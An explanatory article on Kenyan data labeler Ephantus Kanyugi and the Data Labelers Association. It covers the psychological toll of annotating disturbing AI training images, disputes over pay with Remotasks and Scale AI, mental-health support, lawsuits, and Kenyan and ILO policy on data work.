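# Ephantus Kanyugi on the psychological toll of labeling disturbing AI training data

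## Who Ephantus Kanyugi is and how data labeling reaches Kenya

Ephantus Kanyugi is a Kenyan data labeler and vice-president of the Data Labelers Association (DLA), a workers' association in Nairobi. In October 2025, he told the French news agency AFP (2025) that people who prepared images for AI systems spent whole days looking at corpses and crime scenes, tracing the wounds so that software could learn from them, and that they got no mental-health support. He was 30 at the time and had labeled images since 2018. CTV News also published the AFP report, under the title *Gruelling low paid human work behind generative AI curtain*.

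Much of data labeling involves ordinary subjects, such as traffic or furniture, and these tasks are the easiest examples for understanding how the work is done.

### What a data labeler does

Data labeling, or annotation, means marking up images, video, text or sound by hand so that an AI system can learn from the marks. For a self-driving car, for example, a worker opens a photograph from a car's camera, along with instructions and a list of categories such as car, cyclist and pedestrian. If the photograph shows a woman crossing the road, the worker may drag a rectangle around her, which takes seconds but also includes some road and sky. If the client wants segmentation, which means tracing an object's exact outline, the worker clicks point by point along the edges of her coat, bag and shoes, then picks "pedestrian" from the list. The software stores the outline with the photograph and shows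 the next picture.

The developer ends up with a very large set of pictures, each with a worker's outlines attached. During training, the model receives a picture without the worker's outline and produces its own, which is useless at first. A program compares the two outlines pixel by pixel and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. Engineers often score the result by dividing the area the two outlines share by the total area they cover, so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. After enough repetitions, the model can outline pedestrians in pictures that nobody has labeled.

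The worker's outline counts as correct by definition, so a sloppy one teaches the model something false. This is presumably why platforms in Kenya demand accuracy of at least 98%, a figure Joan Kinyua, the DLA's president, gave the journalist Saumya Kalia in *Data Work Under Big Tech Is A Form Of Modern Slavery* (2026). The procedure is the same for every picture, including pictures of wounds.

Content moderation is a different job from data labeling, although people often confuse them. A moderator reviews posts on a social media service and decides which ones break its rules, while a labeler produces training examples. Both jobs are called data work, and the DLA accepts people who do either.

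### From the developer to the worker

AI developers buy much of this work from other companies. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research centre SOMO, Margarida Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work, 20 of them based in the United States. She worked from public sources, and the industry discloses little about its suppliers, so the true number is probably higher.

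Some of these intermediaries are outsourcing firms, such as Sama and CloudFactory, both active in Nairobi, which hire workers to do data work for clients. Their workers do shifts in an office for hourly or monthly pay, often on short contracts. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, one Sama employee described to Arends (2026) a routine of checking in biometrically at 10 p.m., working with attendance software running in the background, and going home after 6 a.m.

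A labeling platform, by contrast, is a website where people working from home earn a fee for each task that the client accepts. They have no shifts or office, and their only connection to the job is an account that the platform can close. Remotasks, which belongs to the American company Scale AI, was an important platform in Kenya for some years. Scale AI told Silva that Remotasks workers "are independent contractors who choose when and how much they work", and that safeguards keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage.

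Office work is not much more secure. Nerima Wako-Ojiwa, a Kenyan civil rights activist, said in CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* that some contracts last a month, some a week and some only a few days. Workers can also lose their jobs when a client leaves, as more than 1,000 people did when Meta ended its work with Sama in Nairobi in April 2026.

Each additional intermediary takes a share of the money. Documents reviewed by CBS News show that OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour per worker, while the workers received about $2 an hour. Sama says this was a fair wage for the region. Intermediaries also hide the buyer from the workers. According to Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, one investigation found that Kenyans labeling for Remotasks did not know it was a subsidiary of Scale AI or which system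 their work would train. Scale AI's clients have included OpenAI, Microsoft and the US Defense Department.

Kinyua told the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, in an interview that so much of this work goes to Kenya because young Kenyans have degrees, speak English and are online, but there are no jobs for them. CBS News put youth unemployment as high as 67%, with a million young people entering the job market each year, and reported that President William Ruto had offered technology companies financial incentives to come. Kenya's five core labour statutes were last comprehensively revised in 2007 and make no provision for platform or remote work, according to Global Compact Kenya.

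### Kanyugi's years at CloudFactory and Remotasks

Most of what is on record about Kanyugi's career comes from one long interview that Dutch podcaster Martijn Arets conducted in Nairobi about four months after the DLA's launch. Arets writes in *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* that Kanyugi had always liked computers but studied economics because finance seemed to offer better prospects. He graduated in 2016 but could not find a job because he had no experience or connections. He sold clothes on the street and looked after animals until a friend mentioned vacancies at CloudFactory, which required no qualifications, only a test of analytical thinking and computer skills. He joined in 2018, according to *Labelling the Future*, The Gig Work Podcast's summary of the same interview.

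He worked four-hour shifts at the office, doing simple tasks in the morning and a harder project in the afternoon, and labeled images one day and maps another. He told Arets that he found the work interesting, but he complained about the terms. He earned around 20,000 Kenyan shillings (about $180) a month and spent about $80 of that on commuting. Regular employees had insurance, a pension, bonuses and maternity leave, while freelancers like him earned only for the hours they worked and had to hope they still had a place after an illness.

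Kinyua, who moved to CloudFactory from Sama, gives much the same account. She told Kalia that workers signed a new contract every month and could expect 24,000 shillings at most, because anything above that was taxable. Kanyugi also says his pay was just under the tax threshold. The two are colleagues and campaign together, so their accounts are not fully independent, but the details agree closely. *Life After Meta* (2026), an article from WageIndicator, a foundation that collects wage data, reports that CloudFactory now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects.

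Kanyugi discovered Remotasks in 2020 and thinks he was among the first people in Kenya to sign up. It paid him $10 to $20 an hour at the start. For a while he worked eight hours a day at CloudFactory and another eight for Remotasks, but he soon left CloudFactory and worked sixteen hours a day on Remotasks. Kinyua also did both jobs, but she had no laptop or Wi-Fi at home. At the end of the day she pretended to leave CloudFactory, hid in the washroom until everyone had gone, and then used the office computers for Remotasks. CloudFactory found out and fired her for breach of contract.

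Working from home moved the costs onto the worker. Kanyugi told Computer Weekly that labelers had to invest in an education, a good machine and a fast connection, only to earn a few cents per task. He said companies had little reason to pay more because when someone left in frustration "they already have someone in the pipeline". His own rate fell as more people joined. The platform could refuse a whole batch because he had marked one image badly or taken too long, and then he received nothing for those hours. He had to keep his webcam on and tracking software running while he worked, and he told Arets he had no idea whether the company kept the recordings. He added that some projects contained nude images or pictures of dead people.

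### The closure of Remotasks and the dispute over pay

President Ruto gave the labeling platform Remotasks favorable publicity in February 2024, when he told a summit in Dubai about a student he had met who earned money through it. A few weeks later, the company emailed its Kenyan users that it was "discontinuing operations in your current location, effective immediately", as quoted on 15 March in TechMoran's *Remotasks Shuts Down Operations in Kenya, Leaving Gig Workers Jobless* (2024).

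For some workers the trouble had begun earlier, in December 2023, according to *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (2024), a collection of interviews by Mophat Okinyi, a former Remotasks worker. AirTM, the service through which they were paid, announced that it was investigating money from Remotasks, and they could not withdraw it. AirTM then froze their accounts, citing claims that the workers had obtained the funds improperly, and sent the money back to Remotasks. On 9 March 2024 Remotasks shut their work accounts as well. One man told Okinyi that he could no longer pay his rent and had moved in with a friend.

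Kanyugi's best-known statement came that November, when the American television programme *60 Minutes* interviewed him with Kinyua and three other former Remotasks workers. The interview appears in CBS News' *Training AI takes heavy toll on Kenyans working for $2 an hour*, and Rev's *Training AI Takes a Heavy Toll on Kenyans* is a transcript of the broadcast. Kanyugi said that the day before payday, "they close the account and say that you violated a ...", and that the company does not pay for the work already done. Another member of the group agreed that this was almost common and said workers had no way to complain. Kanyugi did not say on air whether it had happened to him or how often he had seen it.

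Kinyua told Kalia that Remotasks deactivated her own account around the time of her daughter's birthday, for breaking guidelines she had not known about. She received no money, and nobody answered her appeals.

Scale AI told *60 Minutes* that any work done "in line with our community guidelines was ...". A year later, it told AFP that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, closed accounts for breaches of its internal rules, and paid for all completed tasks. The DLA was by then considering legal action.

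Both statements could be true. A company that closes an account for a violation and withholds pay for the work involved can still say it paid for everything within its rules, even though the worker never received that money. The dispute is over whether the violations were real, which the company decided itself, and workers had no usable way to appeal. The timing Kanyugi describes, just before payday, would be damning if account records confirmed it, but neither he nor Scale AI has given figures. Okinyi describes money going back from AirTM to Remotasks, which could have been recorded as paid in one set of books without reaching any worker.

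Scale AI's explanation that individual workers committed breaches does not account for the March 2024 email, which ended operations in a whole country. The company may have had earlier closures in mind when it answered AFP.

### How the Data Labelers Association came about

By then a group of labelers had already begun to organise, prompted by research interviews. Berhan Taye, a researcher from Stanford, was studying the harms of AI development and wanted to know about the conditions of Kanyugi and his colleagues. Kanyugi told Arets that he had been too deep in the work to recognise exploitation while it was happening, and that he understood his situation as unlawful only after meeting Taye. Kinyua, who seems to be describing the same project, told Kalia that her job as a research assistant was to interview 50 to 100 people with a background like hers. She too had assumed that the conditions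 were normal. Both formed their present view of the work partly in conversation with researchers, after years of doing it. That is no reason to doubt the facts they report, though they came to describe those facts in terms of rights and violations only later.

The friends first thought of doing something about skills, since labelers learn little that employers in other fields will pay for. The researcher thought the problem was bigger and urged them to set up an organization that could represent workers. At the end of 2023, Kanyugi and nine others formed a collective. They wanted a trade union but found that difficult in Kenya, so they settled on an association.

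They spent 2024 talking to people, many of whom had never heard of data labeling. At a workshop in Nairobi in August, they met content moderators from Essen, Germany, who had won screen breaks and special glasses to reduce eye strain. Kinyua writes in *Organizing Across Borders*, her history of the association, that this meeting persuaded the Kenyans to seek legal recognition. The Pulitzer Center lists Kanyugi as programs manager of "Data Labelers Kenya" on a panel at a Nairobi town hall that same year. The association officially launched on 13 February 2025, with money from three research and advocacy groups abroad, including the AI Now Institute. It set out to win better pay, legal help and mental-health support for its members, and has since drafted a code of conduct for employers.

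Computer Weekly reported 339 members in the first week. Arets reported 800 a few months later, as did AFP in October 2025, and WageIndicator reported 1,100 by June 2026. Much of the early growth came through the founders' old jobs. All ten had been trainers, and they still had contact details for the thousands of new labelers they had taught between them. The totals are the association's own and would be hard for an outsider to check, because most members keep their membership secret for fear of losing work. Kinyua says the non-disclosure agreements workers sign, which forbid them to talk about their work, also bar them from joining unions. Kanyugi told WageIndicator that, by his estimate, the DLA had met and trained around 30,000 workers in six months, far more than have joined.

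He now runs the association's programmes as well as serving as vice-president, and he sometimes speaks in Kinyua's place, as he did at a conference in November 2025, according to MEA-INDL's *Building Ethical AI from the Ground Up* (2025). He has probably stopped labeling. Kinyua told Kalia in 2026 that all the members were still doing such work except "the three of us", apparently meaning herself, Kanyugi and the association's secretary, Michael Geoffrey Asia. So when Kanyugi talks about what labelers see, he may be drawing on his own years at CloudFactory and Remotasks or on what members have told him, and it can be hard to tell which from a short quotation.

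## What labelers see, and how the work is said to harm them

Kanyugi described the disturbing pictures differently in two interviews. In mid-2025, he told Arets that "the images I had to classify were sometimes very disturbing", and that some projects contained nude images or images of dead people. In October, he told AFP, "You have to spend your whole day looking at dead bodies and crime scenes". He added that labelers had to "zoom into the wounds of dead people" to outline them for the AI, and that they got no mental-health support.

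Kanyugi's description to AFP is much stronger than the one he gave Arets. Both can be true, because a labeler assigned to a project full of crime scenes may see little else until it ends. He said "I" to Arets, but to AFP he said "you" and talked about labelers in general. People often say "you" about their own lives, so he may have traced wounds himself, or he may have heard about it from DLA members. Only the Arets interview makes it clear that he personally worked on pictures of the dead.

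AFP's report opens with a generative AI system that learns to write autopsy reports from thousands of crime scene images, but AFP does not name the system or attribute its purpose or the number of images to Kanyugi. He does not identify the client or the project in either interview, and he may not know who the client was, since labelers often don't. He also does not say when he did this work, how many images he handled, or whether he has received a diagnosis. His remark to Arets comes just after a passage about Remotasks, which hints that he saw the pictures there. The Gig Work Podcast's summary of the interview mentions image, video and map annotation at CloudFactory, but no graphic material there or at Remotasks.

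### How a labeler traces a wound

This is a rough reconstruction of a single task, based on Kanyugi's description and how segmentation normally works. The details are illustrative.

A photograph on the labeler's screen shows a man lying on a kitchen floor with a cut on his forearm. Next to it are the instructions and a list of categories, perhaps "wound", "blood" and "clothing". At normal size the cut is a dark mark a few millimetres long, so she zooms in until it fills the screen. She clicks along its edge point by point, deciding at each one where the damaged skin ends and dried blood or shadow begins. She closes the outline, picks "wound" from the list, checks the line and moves on to the next injury, submitting the picture when she has outlined them all. If a reviewer finds an edge too loose, the labeler may get the picture back and have to study the same wound again, or she may not be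 paid for it.

She has to zoom in because small errors matter more on small objects. Suppose the client scores her outline by its overlap with the correct one, as engineers score a model's, and she draws one pixel too far out on every side. She scores about 98.5% on a car measuring 400 by 200 pixels, but the same error lowers her score to about 87% on a wound measuring 40 by 20 pixels. Requirements can be strict even on ordinary projects. In BMZ Digital's *5 Questions for…Joan Kinyua*, Kinyua says she had to stay above 95% every day, and that scoring 94% meant no bonus and a compulsory Saturday shift.

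A content moderator can often tell at a glance that a picture breaks the rules and then look away, but a labeler who traces wounds has to keep looking at the part she would most like to avoid. Tracing plausibly does more harm per picture, though concentrating on edges might also help her keep some emotional distance from the dead person.

Psychiatrists accept that pictures seen at work can cause trauma. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study of content moderators, says the standard American diagnostic manual does not normally count exposure through a screen as a possible cause of PTSD, but makes an exception for work. Someone who spends days outlining wounds could therefore meet the first condition for the diagnosis, which is exposure to a traumatic event or repeated exposure to its details. Most people who meet that condition never develop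 PTSD. The study cites an estimate that 4% of people exposed to potentially traumatic events do.

### Falling pay and longer days

In an AFP report published by CTV News, Kanyugi says people develop anxiety, depression, and eye and back problems "because you're working 20 hours a day or six days a week". He adds that they then get poor pay or none.

Arets reports that Kanyugi's own pay on Remotasks started at $10 to $20 an hour and eventually fell to $2 for three hours' work, while the tasks became more complicated. At about 67 cents an hour, a sixteen-hour day brought in less than $11. Because one bad image could get a whole batch rejected, he also had to stay accurate however tired he was. The one example he gives Arets of a rejected series comes from a job supplying pictures rather than labeling them. A client promised him £10 for 12 photos or videos of children playing, then paid nothing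 because one was "no good".

AFP reports a much lower figure for Remotasks, about one US cent for tasks that can take several hours, but doesn't say who earned it. Kanyugi's $2 for three hours is the better figure for Kenya because he is describing his own pay.

The 20-hour days are less certain. Kanyugi told WageIndicator in 2026 that he had "heard of people" who did three jobs at once and left their chairs only to use the toilet or get food. He reports working at most 16 hours a day himself. Edwin Mwaura, who has labeled data in Kenya for eight years, told WageIndicator that some people get back pain from sitting for 16 or 18 hours and sleep only briefly before they start again.

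The DLA and WageIndicator also surveyed Kenyan data workers and published preliminary results in June 2026. The highest figure WageIndicator mentions is 229 paid hours in a month, or about 53 a week. Someone working twenty hours a day would pass that total in twelve days. The figure excludes unpaid work, such as training and searching for new tasks, of which women reported an average of 20 hours a month. Even so, twenty-hour days seem occasional rather than routine among those who answered, though people working such long hours may not have had time to take part.

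Six in ten respondents called the work mentally exhausting. Only 57 people completed the survey, all volunteers. The DLA, which campaigns on these issues, helped to design and distribute it. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The survey also coincided with mass layoffs after Meta left Sama. Nine in ten respondents were worried about their future, and WageIndicator acknowledges that the layoffs may have raised the figures.

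Exhaustion is also different from trauma, and the published results do not cover graphic images. They show that workers with very insecure jobs were more likely to be exhausted, and that the risk rose at around age 30. This fits Kanyugi's complaint about hours and pay but does not test what he says about wounds.

### Michael Geoffrey Asia's eight months

Michael Geoffrey Asia, the DLA's secretary, has given a much fuller first-hand account of harm from disturbing material. In *What It's Like to Be a Data Labeler Training AI*, a 404 Media podcast interview recorded in Nairobi, he says he labeled pornography eight hours a day for eight months. He had to put 12 to 15 tags on every second of video, or at least 7,200 for a ten-minute film, which made it impossible to look away.

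He became numb to nudity, could no longer be intimate with his wife and went to therapy for six months. He also came across a 13-year-old in the material and did not know whom to report it to. He says it has never left his mind.

Asia's labeling may not have been for AI training, though what he had to watch was the same either way. He believed the tags helped visitors to pornographic websites find videos, which would explain why the client wanted so many tags. His instructions came from a no-reply email address, and he never learned who had sent them. Koebler, the journalist who interviewed him, describes the employer as an AI data labeling company in *'A.I. Is African Intelligence'*.

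Asia's distress is hard to attribute to labeling alone, because so much else was happening to him. He worked at Sama during the day, had a chat job from four to nine, and then labeled pornography until three or four in the morning. He had also borrowed about $17,000 to pay for his child's cancer treatment. In the chat job he posed as invented characters and exchanged intimate messages with lonely strangers. In *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor*, Asia (2025) says he was paid five cents a message and attributes his withdrawal from his wife to guilt about lying for a living. In the podcast, he connects their difficulties with the pornography. Koebler attributes his insomnia, PTSD and sexual problems to the two jobs together.

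He did these jobs during the same period, so his history cannot show how he would have been with only one of them. The pornography may have caused his numbness, the night shifts his insomnia, and the chats his guilt, and some of these explanations are probably right.

### Images, hours and insecurity

Interviews with larger groups have the same limitation. For *Digital chains, mental strains*, Chukunzira interviewed moderators and labelers in Nairobi and found anxiety, burnout and trauma among people who faced graphic content, control by algorithms, irregular income and isolation. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), based on interviews with 113 workers in Kenya and three other countries, reports PTSD and substance dependency, again among labelers and moderators together. These interviews are good evidence that the problems occur in the same jobs, but they don't show how much of the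 distress would remain without the images or with proper pay.

Gauthier and colleagues made the best attempt to isolate the effect of disturbing material. They compared 19 content moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labeled data or provided technical support and did not expect to see anything distressing. Both groups worked about 37 hours a week, and more than half of each earned over $90,000 a year, so hours and pay cannot easily explain a difference between them.

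Clinical interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms at an average of 4.9 out of 80, compared with 0.04 in the comparison group. Only one moderator met the full criteria for PTSD. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, because interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying exposure. Just one person in the comparison group had one at work, so the others seem to have received zeros automatically. On a questionnaire the workers filled in themselves, the two groups did not differ significantly.

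The result for depression and related conditions is more convincing. Moderators were about eight times as likely as the comparison group to have a current mood disorder, although in groups this small that could mean six people compared with one. Hazardous drinking, however, was more common in the comparison group (38.5%) than among the moderators (10.5%).

So there is some evidence that disturbing material does harm even when pay and hours are decent. But it comes from American moderators, and the labelers in the study did not see such material, so neither group had the job Kanyugi describes.

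It is less clear whether more hours with such material do more harm. In a separate survey of 166 moderators working for contractors abroad, Gauthier and colleagues found that daily hours spent on distressing content did not predict the severity of PTSD or depression, but distress over unwanted memories of the material did. However, they analyzed both factors together. If longer exposure makes the memories more distressing, and that distress causes the symptoms, the hours would look harmless when they were not. Earlier surveys they cite found more distress among moderators with more exposure.

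There is little research on labelers themselves. *Locating Risk* (2025) notes that the financial risks of such work have received far more attention than the effects of disturbing content on the people who handle it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a paper on people who rank AI models' answers, finds that most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling.

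Job insecurity can harm labelers even without disturbing images, as Kinyua's experience with Remotasks shows. She told Kalia that losing her account set off a panic attack. She had already planned how to spend the pay she never received, and without it she could not buy diapers. She kept quiet about her anxiety attacks because she was afraid of what her friends would think. This is only one case, but the cause is unusually clear, and it fits the link between job insecurity and exhaustion in the 2026 survey.

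Long hours are the hardest to separate from the rest, because low pay causes them. At 67 cents an hour, a labeler earns a little over $5 in eight hours. If she is labeling crime scenes, every extra hour she works to earn more is another hour of looking at them.

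## The missing mental-health support and what companies say they provide

In the AFP report that CTV News published, Kanyugi described days spent looking at corpses and immediately added, "Mental health support was not provided." He did not name the company or say whether he meant counseling or something simpler, such as a warning. In his interview with Arets a few months earlier, he did not complain directly about support, but he said the DLA wanted to offer free workshops and guidance to labelers struggling after seeing shocking images, which suggests that employers were not doing so.

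A company can support a labeler by warning her before a task, letting her refuse it, giving her breaks, employing a counselor and paying for treatment if she becomes ill. Kanyugi's short sentence could refer to all of these kinds of support or only to counseling.

### What the companies told AFP

Scale AI, which owns Remotasks, acknowledged that some of its work includes sensitive content. It said it always warns workers in advance, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers them mental-health resources and an anonymous support hotline. In AFP's account of the reply, the company does not mention breaks or treatment.

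Anthropic, which works with the labeling company Surge AI, told AFP that its subcontractors must follow wellbeing rules for workers who handle sensitive content and pay labelers at least $16 an hour. OpenAI said it has strict rules for subcontractors on workplace safety, fair pay, non-discrimination and workers' rights, and takes action when subcontractors break them. Microsoft and Meta declined to discuss their dealings with Scale AI.

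These replies don't answer Kanyugi directly, partly because he named no project, client or year. Scale AI described its policy in October 2025, nineteen months after Remotasks left Kenya, and AFP doesn't say when the hotline opened. The hotline may have existed all along without labelers in Nairobi hearing of it, or Scale AI may have set it up later. Old task instructions and welcome messages from Remotasks would help settle this, but neither side seems to have published any. Kanyugi may also have been thinking of CloudFactory, which AFP does not quote.

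Kanyugi earned about 67 cents an hour, so either Anthropic's pay rule didn't cover his work or a subcontractor broke it. Most likely he was not labeling for Anthropic. But even a good rule is hard for labelers to use if they don't know which developer they are working for, because they can't tell that developer when a subcontractor ignores it.

Research on similar workers makes Kanyugi's complaint plausible. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid* (2025), which draws on 81 questionnaires and nine months of observation, found inadequate psychological support among African content moderators. The researchers worked with a moderators' union, so the respondents may have been unhappier than most. Chukunzira also found limited support in her Nairobi interviews, which included labelers. Neither study can show what Scale AI offered on a particular project.

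### Warnings, and the lawsuits against Scale AI

American workers have gone to court to dispute Scale AI's claim about warnings. Morgante (2025), in *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*, reports that contractors who helped train generative AI models filed a class action in federal court in Northern California on 17 January 2025. They accuse Scale AI, Smart Ecosystem and Outlier AI of failing to disclose accurately how disturbing the content would be. AFP saw court documents from the American cases that describe workers having to converse with a chatbot about how to poison or murder someone.

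The plaintiffs in *Schuster v. Scale AI* allege depression, anxiety, PTSD and "moral injury", according to Workforce Bulletin's *Training Artificial Intelligence and Employer Liability*. Moral injury is lasting distress over doing or witnessing something that violates one's conscience.

Scale AI and the contractors could both be right about whether warnings existed. A notice that a task contains "sensitive content" is a warning, but it would not prepare someone to spend an afternoon on murder scenarios. The contractors complain about the accuracy of the warnings, and Scale AI did not tell AFP how specific its warnings are.

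*Schuster* appears to still be open, with no reported ruling on the psychological claims and no reported settlement. In a separate dispute over pay, *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a 2026 post by the law firm King & Siegel, reports that Scale AI agreed to a $12.5 million settlement of claims that it had wrongly treated its workers as independent contractors. A San Francisco court has given the settlement preliminary approval, and Scale AI denies liability. The money is for people who worked while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026, so labelers in Nairobi get none of it. The US Department of Labor has dropped its own investigation of the company, according to Gazetteer SF.

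American courts have treated such claims unevenly. *Court Greenlights TikTok Content Moderators' Lawsuit*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a ruling that let moderators proceed against TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and notes that similar suits against Facebook and the outsourcing company Cognizant had failed. A victory in *Schuster* would concern chatbot training in the United States, not photographs labeled in Kenya, but it could reveal records of what Scale AI told its workers and when.

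### What a right to stop is worth

On a platform that pays only for work it accepts, a labeler who stops partway through a task isn't paid for the time she has already worked. Suppose she takes a task that pays $2 for three hours, the rate to which Kanyugi's earnings fell, and after two hours she can't bear to look at the pictures any longer. She gets nothing if she stops, but one more hour would bring her the whole $2, three times the average hourly rate for the task. Her financial incentive to continue grows the longer she has been looking at the pictures.

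Scale AI could solve much of this problem by paying for unfinished tasks, but AFP does not report whether it does. Kanyugi says Remotasks could withhold pay even for finished work.

Breaks can cost money in the same way, since slowness was another reason Remotasks could reject Kanyugi's work. In the California pay dispute, according to King & Siegel, the lead plaintiff alleged that Scale AI docked workers' pay when tasks ran past its time estimates and moved people to lower-paying projects without notice. Because of the settlement, no court has ruled on those allegations. If a platform works like that, a labeler who leaves her desk for ten minutes after a disturbing photograph loses pay for that time, even if the platform allows breaks.

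Labelers lose less money by refusing a task at the start than by quitting later, but only if another task is available. Kinyua told WageIndicator that labelers could sit at a laptop for hours without knowing when a task would come. For someone in that position, refusing to label crime-scene material may mean earning nothing that day.

AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* cites testimony that moderators at outsourcing firms could lose money for missing their performance targets, even when the content was complex and unclear. The TikTok moderators allege that the company promised to let them opt out of reviewing child pornography through its queue system, but that the system was faulty.

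A right to stop helps a worker most when she gets an accurate warning, has other tasks to choose from, and can refuse without losing pay or her account. Scale AI's reply to AFP covers only the warning.

### Why counseling may not help

Kinyua told Kalia in 2026 that platforms say they have mental-health practitioners, "but usually it's wellness coaches", and that moderators are not supposed to talk about the content they work on. She called this unhelpful.

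A wellness coach may help someone sleep better or manage stress, but cannot normally diagnose or treat PTSD. The confidentiality rule could be a bigger obstacle, because well-established treatments for PTSD often involve the patient going back over what she saw and what it has come to mean to her. A psychologist would struggle to do that with someone who believes she is not allowed to describe the pictures.

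Kinyua was talking about moderators and did not name a platform. But she remembers a similar rule from her own training as a labeler at Sama, where new workers were told not to communicate with anybody if they saw something bad or something wasn't working. Moderators at Sama have also complained about its counseling, and Sama disputes their account.

Stigma keeps some people from seeing any counselor. Kinyua says many workers either don't recognise what the content has done to them or don't want to admit it. She kept quiet about her own anxiety attacks partly because she feared people would stop taking what she said seriously. An anonymous hotline, such as the one Scale AI describes, suits this problem better than a counselor whom colleagues could see them visiting. But workers would have to believe the hotline was anonymous, and Remotasks had required Kanyugi to keep his webcam and tracking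 software on while he worked.

Companies have said less about treatment after the job than about any other part of support. Kinyua told Kalia that Sama gave its workers medical cover but CloudFactory gave her none. Labelers on platforms are contractors and would generally have to pay a psychologist themselves, out of earnings that may barely cover rent. When Remotasks closed its Kenyan accounts in March 2024, any help it offered through them presumably ended too.

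The DLA would like to fill the gap but cannot afford to. In mid-2025, Kinyua listed mental-health workshops and legal support among the association's activities and appealed for funders. Kanyugi told Arets at about the same time that the founders had paid for everything themselves, although outside groups had helped to fund the launch. By 2026 the DLA was looking for mental-health practitioners but still had no money for them. Kinyua wants Kenya's health ministry to help pay for workshops and individual counseling, but told Kalia that its mental-health department had not taken part in the discussion. She has found that contact with other workers eases some of the strain. This costs little, but it does not replace treatment for someone who is ill.

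### The code of conduct and the model contract

Kanyugi told Arets that the DLA decided to start with a code of conduct for employers because legislation takes time. It worked on the code with partners including Kenya's labour and IT ministries and a human rights organisation. AFP reported that the association planned to unveil it in October 2025. Under the code, employers would be asked to provide contracts with fair pay, breaks and freedom to organise, as well as psychological help for anyone whose work involves harmful content. Kanyugi also mentioned sick and maternity leave.

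On a conference page from the following month, MEA-INDL credits Kinyua with a leading part in developing a voluntary code and Kenya's first model contract for AI data workers. The contract matters because a company can ignore a voluntary code it has signed, but a worker can try to enforce a clause in her own contract.

Neither text seems to be publicly available, so it is unclear whether the clause on harmful content requires a qualified clinician or whether a wellness coach would satisfy the code. It is also unclear how many sessions a worker would get and whether the support would continue after she left.

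No company is known to have signed. Kanyugi told Arets that CloudFactory was willing to offer longer contracts, better pay and travel expenses, none of which concerns mental health. CloudFactory has since lengthened some contracts.

SUPERRR Lab's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions* sets out demands that DLA members have also drawn up jointly with data workers from Germany. They want contracts to state explicitly what content the job involves, and an end to non-disclosure agreements that silence workers. Both changes would be cheap compared with counseling. Explicit contracts would warn labelers before they accepted the job rather than right before a task, and ending the agreements would let them tell a psychologist what they had seen.

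### Whether the law requires support

Kenya has no law specifically on data annotation. Michael Geoffrey Asia says companies exploit this when they write contracts. "They know the law is not there," he says in Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*.

Kenya's Occupational Safety and Health Act of 2007 requires whoever runs a workplace to protect the health of the people working there. The duty should cover an office full of labelers, but is much harder to apply to someone tracing wounds in images on her own laptop for an American platform. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya sets standards for AI workers* reports that a Kenyan court has also ordered Meta to provide medical, psychiatric and psychological support to moderators and annotators, so judges can impose such a duty on a particular company without a special law.

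The ICT ministry's draft AI policy proposes broader protections. It calls for "duty-of-care standards" that include safeguards against harmful content and access to mental-health support, as quoted in Mwanaspoti's *AI giants face new minimum pay, mental healthcare rule in Kenya*. The policy would cover annotators as well as moderators, limit prolonged exposure to disturbing material, and apply to foreign companies that use outsourcing firms. The ministry concedes that "existing frameworks provide insufficient safeguards for mental wellbeing", which is close to what Kanyugi and Kinyua have been saying.

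The consultation ran from 21 July to 4 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya* (2026), and there has been no report of the policy's adoption since. Adoption alone would not give labelers an enforceable right, because the draft "does not itself create legally binding obligations", as IT Edge News' *Kenya’s AI Governance Framework Continues to Take Shape* points out.

Another proposal could make it harder to hold AI developers responsible. Kinyua told the AI Now Institute that the Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024, had passed and that it lets workers sue only the outsourcing firm, not the technology company that hired it. She seems to have been mistaken that it had passed. Kipruto's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* still described it as a bill in July 2026, when gig workers were asking the government to amend three of its clauses. Fairwork (2025),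 a research project that assesses working conditions, reports that 35 workers linked to the Africa Tech Workers movement have challenged the draft in court. If Kinyua reads the clause correctly, a labeler harmed by a developer's images could sue only the firm that passed them on.

The Standard reported that in June 2026 the movement also called for international rules requiring mental-health support for tech workers. The occasion was the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards. On 12 June the conference adopted what Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls the first global treaty to set binding standards for gig work.

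The treaty, the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), does not mention mental health. Article 4 requires states to take appropriate measures to prevent occupational diseases and other injuries to platform workers' health, which could include PTSD. Article 5 gives workers a right to leave a situation they reasonably believe poses "an imminent and serious danger to their life or health", and to do so "without suffering undue consequences". Scale AI's reply leaves open whether workers who stop would face such consequences. But a labeler might find it hard to show that the next photograph was an imminent danger, since the harm usually builds up over weeks. She could also ask for a review involving a human if the platform closed her account or withheld her pay.

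The convention defines a platform as a business that organises work through automated decision-making systems. That definition would fit Remotasks well, but it fits an outsourcing firm with its own office less clearly.

The treaty does not yet protect anyone. It takes effect twelve months after two countries have registered their ratifications, so June 2027 at the earliest. It binds only countries that ratify it. Kenya took part in the conference that adopted it, according to Mwanaspoti's *Kenya needs smart gig economy rules*, but Kenyan labelers would gain rights under it only after Kenya's ratification took effect.

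## How the account compares with the moderators' case against Sama and Meta

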